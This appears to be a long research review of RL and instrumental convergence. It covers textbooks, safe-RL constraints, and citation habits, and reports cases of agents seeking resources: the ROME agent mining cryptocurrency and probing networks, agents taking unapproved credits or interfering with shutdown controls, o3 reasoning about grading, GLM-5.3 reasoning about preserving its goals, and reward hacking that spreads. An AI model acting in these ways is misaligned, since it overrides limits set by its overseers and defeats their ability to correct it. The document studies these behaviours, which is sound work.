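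Neither the AI Impacts survey nor the London one reports RL researchers separately in its main results, and both are now old for such a fast-moving field. Gates finished interviewing nine months before ChatGPT came out, and the London team stopped collecting answers in July 2024, before autonomous agents were in common use. Researchers may have changed their minds since. Some evidence suggests, though, that their fears don't simply follow their forecasts. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which Grace and colleagues' respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The median probability of extinction from AI advances stayed at 5%, and the median for extinction through loss of control stayed at 10%.

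## Do textbooks and papers teach and cite the worry?

RL students learn early that a badly chosen reward can make an agent behave dangerously, but their textbooks and lecture notes give much less space to instrumental convergence. Research papers vary more, and some RL researchers now cite Omohundro, Bostrom and the power-seeking theorems, usually as background for their own arguments.

### The standard textbook

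The usual starting point is Sutton and Barto's textbook, whose second edition (2018) closes with six problems for future research. The last is how to make it "acceptably safe" to put RL agents into the physical world, which Sutton and Barto called one of the most pressing areas for research. They acknowledged warnings that AI threatens humanity, and recalled a 2000 talk in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon invoked Prometheus and Pandora's box to remind designers that their decisions shape the future.

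Sutton and Barto discussed two technical hazards at length. A reward may fail to capture what its designer wants, as when Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood. An agent may also do harm while it is still learning. They cited Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on badly chosen rewards, and added that anyone with experience of RL has probably seen a system find unexpected ways to collect reward. By contrast, the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward hacking as having long been a "theoretical curiosity" in classical RL. Sutton and Barto's account is more convincing, since an RL agent on a simulated bicycle was already riding in circles to collect reward in 1998.

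*Superintelligence* also sets out instrumental convergence, but Sutton and Barto did not discuss it. They came closest when they wrote that careful reward design is essential if people have no means to "easily interrupt" an agent. They had in mind an agent that people place somewhere without a good off switch, whereas the robot in Russell's coffee example disables its own off switch.

Some convergent means do appear in the same chapter, but as useful features. For example, a vacuum-cleaning robot learns to predict when its battery will run out and has a built-in reflex to head for the charger. Sutton and Barto also suggested rewarding an agent for its ability to cause changes in its environment, and cited Klyubin and colleagues' work on empowerment. The chapter discusses dangerous rewards a few pages later, but doesn't mention that anyone has connected them with agents that seek control.

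Sutton and Barto looked for remedies in constraints, risk-sensitive policies, multiple objectives and the methods that control engineers use for aircraft and chemical plants. They concluded that the hazards of RL are "not completely different" from ones that engineers already manage well. Alexander Turner read a nearly complete draft before he began work on the power-seeking theorems. He found its attention to alignment heartening but doubted the conclusion, because the problem seemed to him different in kind. The comparison with control engineering is fair for an agent that might crash into something, but weaker for one that, unlike an autopilot, can plan around its engineers.

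### Newer courses and books

At least one course now covers alignment in its main material rather than in the closing pages. Van Roy (2025) opens *Reward Learning*, lecture notes for a Stanford course on MDPs, with King Midas and calls reward hacking a chief concern of AI alignment. He quotes Wiener's 1960 warning about machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere". He then explains why it is hard to give a machine the right purpose, but not why a capable machine might stop people from interfering.

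The notes do use the term "instrumental goals", but in Marklund and colleagues' sense of means to people's ends that designers reward by mistake. Van Roy's example is a chess player who protects the queen only because it helps to win. This closely resembles Omohundro's example of a chess robot, except that the only means Van Roy considers are legal moves.

The notes also describe a possible cure for the mistake, which arises when people choose between recordings of behaviour partly by what they expect to happen next. Suppose one recording shows a robot moving towards some treasure and another shows it moving away, but it reaches the treasure in neither. Van Roy and Marklund proposed scoring each recording like this:

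score = rewards in the recording + estimated value of the final state

If the final states are worth 3 and 1, the new method predicts that people will choose the first recording about 88% of the time, without assigning any reward to the approach. It learns the rewards and values together from people's choices. Van Roy still thinks designers can't gather enough data in advance for complex environments, and he wants agents to keep asking. He suggests that Midas's genie could have checked whether the king meant food as well.

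*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, has a section on alignment that covers much of the same material. It retells Goethe's poem and the story of a reward for cobra heads, then presents the assistance game, in which a machine treats its user's reward function as an unknown part of the environment and infers it from the user's behaviour. It refers readers to other work for the risks of "AGI".

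Another textbook, on AI in general, presents reward maximisation mainly as a capability. The reading list for its RL chapter, *References and Further Reading*, recommends Sutton and Barto and cites *Reward is enough* for the view that many problems can be formulated as reward maximisation. It also recommends a collection of examples of the "creativity" of evolutionary algorithms. Many of the examples are programs that found loopholes in their objectives, which a safety researcher would call reward hacking.

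Safety textbooks have the opposite emphasis. *Introduction to AI safety, ethics, and society* (Hendrycks, 2025) starts with catastrophic risks, including a section on rogue AIs, and then explains how AI works. According to the contents list on the book's website (AISES), the chapter on AI fundamentals has sections on deep learning and scaling laws but none on RL. A student who wants to understand both how reward maximisation works and why it might lead to power-seeking still has to read both kinds of book.

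### What "safe RL" means

RL researchers had their own subject called safety long before most of them discussed alignment. In safe RL, the aim is to keep costs or risks within limits while an agent learns and after people start using it. The usual model is the constrained MDP, which adds one or more costs to the ordinary rewards. The agent looks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

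while keeping the expected value of c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … at or below d

Here c is the cost at each step and d is the limit the designer has chosen. If there are several costs, each has its own limit. A common way to solve the problem is to subtract λc from the reward and adjust the weight λ during training, raising it whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The designer has to decide how many collisions are acceptable, but doesn't have to decide how many parcels a collision is worth.

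This suits hazards that engineers can name and measure, but it does not remove an incentive they left off the list. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 per parcel, and its designers limit it to an average of 0.1 recorded collisions a day. Staff sometimes press its stop button to let people pass.

| Policy | Parcels a day | Recorded collisions a day | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
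| Drive fast | 100 | 0.3 | No |
| Drive carefully | 80 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Drive carefully and cover the stop button | 90 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Drive fast and unplug the collision sensor | 100 | 0 | Yes |

The limit rules out fast driving as long as the sensor works. If the robot can't reach the sensor, its best policy is to cover the stop button, which carries no penalty under the designers' list. If it can reach the sensor, the limit gives it a new reason to tamper, because unplugging the sensor lets it drive fast again. The designers could penalize covering the button and touching the sensor, which would make careful driving the best of the four policies. But a robot with more actions might find a fifth.

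Constraints can still help a great deal with shutdown, which developers know to put on the list. They help less with resource acquisition, because a robot needs some electricity, space and computing power to do its job, and designers have to decide how much of each is too much.

### How long would the list have to be?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to measure how much designers would have to specify. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could rule out either trick once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible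 tricks to list in advance.

They compared two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, doing neither good nor harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold s, which lies between these two cases. To stay above it on average, a very capable agent needs a reward function that carries at least this much information about what people want:

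bits needed ≥ D(s, b) / p

D(s, b) = s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂[(1 − s)/(1 − b)]

The baseline b is roughly how well people fare when the agent maximises a random reward function. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, the designers need to specify many acceptable outcomes, because most will turn out to be impossible.

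With s = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p at one in a million, the designers need at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of them. For D alone to reach one terabyte at s = 0.5, b would need almost five trillion zeros after the decimal point. A value that small is less absurd than it sounds, because an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, and nearly every possible record is gibberish.

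The main weakness is the assumption that knowing how good one outcome is tells you nothing about any other. People don't evaluate outcomes like that, and neither do reward models trained on their choices. Marklund and colleagues also proved a version in which similar outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group have the same reward, and argued that each group might be as hard to bring about as a single outcome. That seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt". If a capable agent can nearly always bring about something in that group, p is close to 1, and the bound in the example falls to little more than two bits.

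They also proved that if designers limit how hard an agent optimises, even a little information about what people want can be enough to improve on doing nothing. Companies already do something like this when they keep a language model close to its original version during RL or stop training early. Much like Silver and Sutton, Marklund and colleagues also recommend updating the reward as the agent works. Their theorem about catastrophe does not cover agents whose reward changes, and it does not directly cover models with frozen weights, which don't explicitly optimise anything once people are using them.

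The proof does not require the agent to protect itself or gather resources. Marklund and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Bostrom's with a different argument, so one can accept instrumental convergence while doubting their theorem, or the reverse.

### Documenting what a system optimises

A policy-minded group of researchers has treated RL risk as a problem of public accountability. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a white paper, proposed that before releasing an RL system, designers write a document explaining what it optimises and what feedback it receives. This would supplement existing documents that describe a system's data and model.

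*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that designers keep updating after release, because a system's actions change the data it later learns from. Predictive policing, for example, may send more patrols to areas with more recorded arrests, which leads to more recorded arrests there. Even an accurate description of the model at release would not reveal that loop.

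A Reward Report would record why the designers chose an objective, which alternatives they considered, and what evidence would change their minds. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. They also apply the idea to systems that don't use RL, because any system that acts on predictions and then retrains on the results has a similar feedback loop.

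This kind of record would help in cases like Facebook's, where a public report could have shown outsiders that the company was maximising clicks and when it stopped. It would also suit the adjustable reward function that Silver and Sutton want, since outsiders otherwise wouldn't know how the reward had changed. But it is a weak defence against an agent that adopts harmful means to an acceptable goal. The delivery robot's report could describe its reward and collision limit perfectly, but the covered stop button would appear in the report only after somebody had noticed it.

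### Who cites Omohundro, Bostrom and the theorems?

The table shows whether five works by mainstream RL researchers cite Omohundro, Bostrom or the theorems by Turner and colleagues, and what each citation is for. Checking reference lists by hand like this is one way to tell how far the worry has entered RL research.

| Work | References | Omohundro | Bostrom | Theorems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
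| Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018) | Hundreds | Only a 1987 report on algorithms | *Superintelligence* | Not yet written |
| *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) | 45 | No | A 2003 essay with the paperclip example | No |
| *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) | 38 | Yes | *The Superintelligent Will* | No |
| Van Roy's lecture notes (2025) | 6 | No | No | No |
| *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) | 41 | Yes | The 2003 essay, *The Superintelligent Will* and *Superintelligence* | Yes |

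Five works are far too few to reveal a trend, especially since Van Roy wrote or co-wrote three of them. But those three show how much citations depend on the occasion. In 2025, Marklund and colleagues explained instrumental convergence accurately in a passage on shutdown and credited Bostrom and Omohundro. Later that year, Van Roy taught the paper's main example in his notes for students but mentioned neither Bostrom nor Omohundro.

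Silver and Sutton cite Bostrom only for the paperclip maximiser, as an example of a bad reward that people could correct in time. They don't cite his argument that such an agent would have reason to prevent the correction. Sutton and Barto also cite him for the problem of bad rewards, and not for what agents do to achieve their objectives.

Marklund and colleagues cite the theorems once, in a survey of related work, for the possibility that advanced AI systems will seek power, and use none of the mathematics. Yang and colleagues' study of bystanders also cites the theorems. These citations show that some people who work on RL know the result and consider it relevant, but not that they accept what safety researchers infer from it. Marklund and colleagues also cite several people who reject the worry, to show how much researchers disagree.

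Counting citations automatically would give misleading results in some of these cases. A search of the textbook's references for Omohundro would find his 1987 report, which appeared two decades before he wrote about AI drives. Marklund and colleagues cite *The Basic AI Drives* in a 2018 reprint, so a program might date the argument ten years too late. They also list *Don't Fear the Terminator* under the name Timothy Carone, although Zador and LeCun wrote it, so a search for papers that cite LeCun would miss this citation.

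### Conferences and acknowledgements

The venues where papers appeared are another sign of acceptance. Several early papers on control appeared at workshops attached to AAAI, a general AI conference: a paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, one on agents that deliberately limit their optimisation in 2016, and a version of the off-switch game in 2017. *AGI Safety Literature Review* appeared at IJCAI, another general AI conference, in 2018. NeurIPS accepted the power-seeking theorems in 2021 and a formal definition of reward hacking in 2022, and AAAI accepted *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* for its 2026 conference. Safety papers can therefore pass ordinary peer review, though most papers at these conferences have nothing to do with RL, and we can't tell from acceptance how many RL researchers read the safety papers.

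Some contacts appear in papers' acknowledgements but not in their reference lists. Silver and Sutton thanked Rohin Shah, a co-author of the theorems, but did not cite the theorems. Marklund and colleagues thanked Stuart Russell in 2026 and received part of their funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A US Army research grant supported their 2025 paper.

Sutton had probably come across the idea of instrumental convergence before he and Barto left convergent means out of their list of hazards in 2018. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) has a chapter on what Omohundro called drives and Bostrom called instrumental goals. Hibbard preferred "unintended instrumental actions", because he thought they were things an agent does rather than things it wants. In the preface he thanked Sutton and Laurent Orseau, among others, for corrections and suggestions. Sutton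 may have read only part of the book, but he had also attended the Puerto Rico conference on AI safety in January 2015.

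## How have researchers responded to resource-seeking in trained agents?

Companies and laboratories that train agents have mostly treated unrequested resource-taking as a security or training problem. They have added safety examples to their training data, reworded training prompts and tried to measure where the behaviour comes from. Their accounts describe some of the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but usually under other names. Few cases are well documented, and it is often unclear whether an agent was reasoning that the resources would help it reach a goal, repeating a habit that training had reinforced, or imitating something it had read.

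### What changed in training

From late 2024, AI companies relied heavily on RL to teach language models to reason and use tools. Before that, they had used it mostly to make answers more pleasing to people. The change affected where the reward comes from, what an agent can do to earn it, and how long the agent works on a task.

For problems with checkable answers, a program can replace the human judge. Alparslan and colleagues explain that in mathematics the program may test whether the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one, and in coding it runs the model's code against tests. If the reward depends only on this check, the model gets the same reward however it passes.

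An agent learning to write software needs a computer to work on. If it can run commands on a cloud server, it may have access to much more than its task requires.

The tasks have also become longer. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes RL methods that let the model learn continuously from long interactions. Some training tasks for a later version, GLM-5.3, would take an experienced engineer several days. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but its maker, Z.ai, said it scored 50% higher on the company's own coding benchmark and credited post-training for the latest gains, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Post-training includes more than RL, so the gains can't all be attributed to RL.

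### An earlier prediction

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) had predicted power-seeking in agents trained in roughly this way. They were at OpenAI, Berkeley and Oxford, and published the paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They imagined using RL to train a large pre-trained model on a wide range of computer tasks. They expected it to exploit flaws in its rewards, develop goals that carried over to new situations, and pursue those goals by gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

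They described two ways an agent might come to seek resources. In Bostrom's account, an agent with almost any far-reaching goal can work out that money and tools would help. Alternatively, because many real tasks involve acquiring resources, training may keep reinforcing this until the agent wants resources for their own sake, without having worked out that they are useful. They cited an experiment in which other researchers rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went on collecting keys long after it had enough for the boxes. The agent had turned a means into an end, much as Marklund and colleagues' badly designed rewards do.

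Ngo and colleagues cited some early evidence of power-seeking in trained models. In text-based games, language models trained to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. In another study, larger models and models given more RL training expressed a stronger desire to gain resources and keep their goals, but the study measured only what the models wrote about themselves.

They assumed that the reward would come from human feedback, which would teach agents to exploit people's mistakes. That assumption now looks dated, because the reward can also come from software tests, which have no beliefs to manipulate, although they can have gaps. But the argument about resources doesn't depend on where the reward comes from.

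Bengio's suggestion that models pick up self-preservation from human text adds a third explanation. Each of the three would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Why the agent takes a resource | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful means | It works out that the resource would help with its goal | It does so in unfamiliar situations, and stops when the resource is useless |
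| Reinforced habit | Taking it went together with reward in training | The behaviour grows during RL and continues when the resource is useless |
| Imitation | It has read about people or AIs doing so | The behaviour appears before RL, and is rarer in a model that never saw such text |

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports a striking case of resource-seeking by ROME, a software agent trained on Alibaba's cloud. Before RL, its developers trained it on code from about a million GitHub repositories and on recordings of stronger models at work.

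Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from servers used to train an agent. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside break-in, but the alerts recurred over several runs. When the developers compared the alert times with their training logs, they found that the alerts matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had tried to reach parts of the internal network and had used the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, though its prompts didn't request either action and its tasks didn't require them.

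Computing power and money are standard examples of convergent means, so the incident seems to directly confirm Omohundro's prediction. The developers called the behaviour "instrumental side effects", which is confusing because an instrumental action is a means to something and a side effect is not.

There is only weak support for the explanation that ROME mined cryptocurrency as a means to some other goal. Its training tasks ended in software tests, which cryptocurrency would not help it pass, and mining took computing power away from training. Mining would make sense as a means only if the agent had a further goal that money could serve, and the developers reported no sign of one.

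Training could have reinforced mining as a habit if mining happened to coincide with success. The alerts would then probably have become more frequent as training went on, but the developers saw no clear pattern over time. This is some evidence against a growing habit, though firewall alerts are a poor way to count episodes.

Imitation seems at least as likely an explanation. A million code repositories almost certainly include mining software, and an agent that tries many commands might reproduce some of it. If so, ROME was copying what people do with spare GPUs, and stories about dangerous AI had little influence on its behavior.

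A few checks could narrow down why the agent mined cryptocurrency. The developers could run the pre-RL model on the same tasks, and compare the rewards of episodes with and without mining. They could also find out whose wallet would have received the coins. An address copied from a public repository would suggest imitation, while one that the agent had created and recorded would suggest planning. The account of the incident reports none of these checks, nor how many episodes involved mining.

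### How an unrewarded habit can spread

RL can make a behaviour more common even if the behaviour does nothing to earn reward. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and takes extra computing power in four of the attempts. Three of those four succeed, and so does one of the other four. If the next round of training copies only the successes, the share of attempts that take extra computing power rises from 50% to 75%. A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, gives the same result:

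change in share = covariance of reward and behaviour ÷ average reward

The covariance is the average of reward times behaviour, minus the product of their separate averages. Here that is 3/8 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.125, and dividing by the average reward of 0.5 gives a rise of 0.25. Training reinforces the behaviour whether the extra computing power caused the successes or the more skilful attempts also happened to involve taking more of it.

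*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea with a small simulated policy and GRPO, a common RL method for language models that compares each attempt with others at the same task. The reward function stayed the same, and only the behaviour's starting frequency and its correlation with good actions varied. The behaviour became more common when it correlated with reward and rarer when it went with poor actions. These changes closely matched the Price equation. The behaviour could not spread if no action showed it at the start.

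Imitation and habit can therefore work together. Pre-training supplies a behaviour, and RL makes it common if it happens to accompany success. An agent that had never encountered cryptocurrency mining would be much less likely to try it.

RL can also make unwanted behaviour rarer, as it apparently did in the OLMo model that Alparslan and colleagues tested. A 32-billion-parameter version showed a similar fall, from 35.5% of answers before preference training and RL to 22.4% at the end. The wording of the prompts explained only about 15% of the variation in scores, so the trend doesn't seem to come from a changing reaction to alarming language. The researchers suggest that training with automatic checks may narrow a model's behaviour towards reasoning that passes the checks, without creating open-ended pressure to seek power.

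*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper, compared RL-trained models with other language models on InstrumentalEval, a benchmark developed for the comparison. The models only have to write answers to the benchmark's prompts, and those answers may well echo fiction about AI.

### What do agents do when the official route is blocked?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models act in seven computer tasks that resemble ordinary office work. Each task has an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can use its assigned GPU quota or submit the job under an account with more generous limits. In others, the shortcut is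 to interfere with controls that would shut down a machine or a training run.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made eight versions of each task, varying whether anyone was watching, how high the stakes were, whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether the shortcut was useful, and whether the official route worked. Each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers scored the runs by the computer's final state, then made two corrections after reading the transcripts.

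| Group | Runs | Runs with the shortcut | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All models and tasks | 1,680 | 86 | 5.1% |
| Two Gemini models | 336 | 57 | 17% |
| The other eight models | 1,344 | 29 | 2.2% |
| The three tasks with most cases | 720 | 73 | 10% |
| The other four tasks | 960 | 13 | 1.4% |

Two of the eight versions allowed the shortcut, so the 5.1% is not purely a rate of rule-breaking. The differences between models are just as important. All of the models had the same opportunities to take the shortcut, and most rarely did, which counts against the idea that any capable agent will take whatever resources would help it.

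Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the share of runs that used the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 of the 210 runs in that version. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

An agent that reasons about means would behave this way, following the rules when the official route is open and breaking them when it is blocked. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1, the official route works 90% of the time and the shortcut 95%, and breaking a rule costs the agent 0.1. The shortcut is then worth 0.85, so the agent prefers the official route, worth 0.9, unless that route is blocked and worth nothing. Imitation of stories about AI explains the behavior less well, because dramatic stakes should prompt such imitation more than a broken procedure does.

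The result could also be explained by habit. During RL, an agent meets many tasks in which the obvious method fails and only a workaround earns reward, so it may have learned to look for workarounds when it gets stuck. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results don't show whether RL made the shortcuts more common. Running the same tests on models from before and after RL would help answer that. They call the actions "instrumental convergence behaviour" but say that the label doesn't imply a particular cause.

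Researchers had good reason to be careful when interpreting shutdown tests. Earlier tests had reported high rates of sabotage when a model faced shutdown during simple mathematics tasks, but a follow-up analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and the wording of the prompts. If an agent's instructions appear to put finishing the task first, it may disable a shutdown mechanism to follow them. Researchers also note that role-play can make it hard to tell a model's own tendencies from those of the character it is playing.

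### Models that reason about their training

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had reasoned more and more about reward, grading and oversight during RL meant only to improve its abilities. The increase came before any safety training, and longer reasoning didn't explain it. OpenAI's researchers called this "metagaming" and described it as "convergently useful", since knowing how a task is graded helps a model earn reward in many environments. This is close to Bostrom's argument, except that training may select the useful trait without any agent planning to acquire it.

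The rise during RL shows that pre-training text can't be the whole explanation, because the model had already read that text when RL began. But RL may have amplified something the model first learned by reading. Metagaming is not the same as misconduct. On the tests OpenAI studied most closely, the share of misaligned actions stayed high in several cases but did not clearly rise with metagaming reasoning.

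In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might shape later models. For instance, it sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They had not tried to prompt such reasoning, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

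This resembles goal preservation, which is on Bostrom's list of convergent means. Ngo and colleagues had predicted that an agent might behave well in training so that training would not change its goals. In the examples from GLM-5.3, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. The predicted reasoning had appeared, but without evidence of the bad goals Ngo and colleagues expected it to protect. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to keep bad goals.

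Their best guess is that the pattern developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during RL, which would make it largely a reinforced habit. Imitation is also plausible, since models can read a great deal about how developers train them. GLM-5.2 is a useful comparison because it has the same base model as GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.2 never reasons this way, something in GLM-5.3's later training must have contributed.

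Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing text about specific training environments and tests from pre-training data, and colleagues at the research group Geodesic are working on experiments. A model trained without such text might stop reasoning about its training. That alone wouldn't prove that earlier models had been imitating such text, because filtering also removes the knowledge an agent would need to reason about its training as a means to its own goals.

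### Does cheating in training spread?

Reward hacking is much more common than cryptocurrency mining, and researchers disagree about how far its effects reach. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks could then behave badly in unrelated situations. If that is right, a small flaw in a test can affect how a model behaves in general.

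OpenAI later ran some of that study's tests on o3 before its safety training and saw no misaligned behaviour. This doesn't refute the study, because o3 had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during the relevant part of training and so had less opportunity to generalise from it to broader misalignment. A fairer test would compare models that had reward hacked equally often in training.

How often newer models cheat may also depend more on the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same statement lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

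If the habit ignored context, one sentence would not have reduced it so sharply. The result fits a model that considers what its situation calls for, though training could also have taught it to avoid shortcuts whenever a prompt mentions a test. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one added sentence in one environment, and Fable 5.2 still cheated on another task with exploitable flaws.

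### What developers changed

ROME's developers first treated the mining as a security incident and continued to describe it mainly in those terms. They searched their logs for similar behaviour and grouped it under "general-security issues", with categories for security, controllability and trustworthiness. They then built tasks that tempt the agent to act unsafely, such as a coding job where altering protected system files looks like a convenient shortcut. They recorded safe ways to complete these tasks and added them to the data for later training, including RL.

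*Let It Flow* treats cheating on tests separately, as a data-quality problem. It explains that a faulty test can reward a wrong solution and teach the agent to exploit the test. Recorded attempts therefore had to pass simple automatic checks, a language-model judge and a rerun in a sandbox, and experts inspected a sample.

Both fixes are sensible, but the safety examples cover only misbehavior the developers had thought of or already seen, and nobody on the team had expected mining. The developers wrote that current models remain "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability" and called for more research.

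Anthropic has studied inoculation prompting, which changes the prompt used in training but not the reward. The prompt openly asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as passing the tests by any means. The model may still learn to cheat, but it learns to do so on request, which should make it less likely to cheat when nobody asks. Other researchers have used the method during RL and found that it can reduce reward hacking. Anthropic's researchers warn that it is hard to tell in advance which prompts will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Developers must also know which behaviour to name, so the method suits cheating on tests better than something as unexpected as cryptocurrency mining.

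OpenAI's researchers are wary of training directly against metagaming, because a model might stop writing down such reasoning but continue to do it. They use the reasoning that models still write down to develop ways to detect metagaming, and they are working with Apollo Research to study how it arises.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks for further safety evaluation. TechNode reports the delay alongside the model's improved ability to find and exploit security flaws. Højmark and Newman's findings came out two months later, so they can't have prompted the delay. Højmark and Newman want developers who find similar reasoning during training to say so publicly.

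Developers have also begun to help measure the causes of resource-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research contributed to the work, although the wider research agenda is Apollo's own. The researchers tested the method on several RL set-ups. In an incident like ROME's, such a calculation could show whether reward was making the mining more common. If it wasn't, the developers would have to look for the cause in what the model had read or was trying to achieve.
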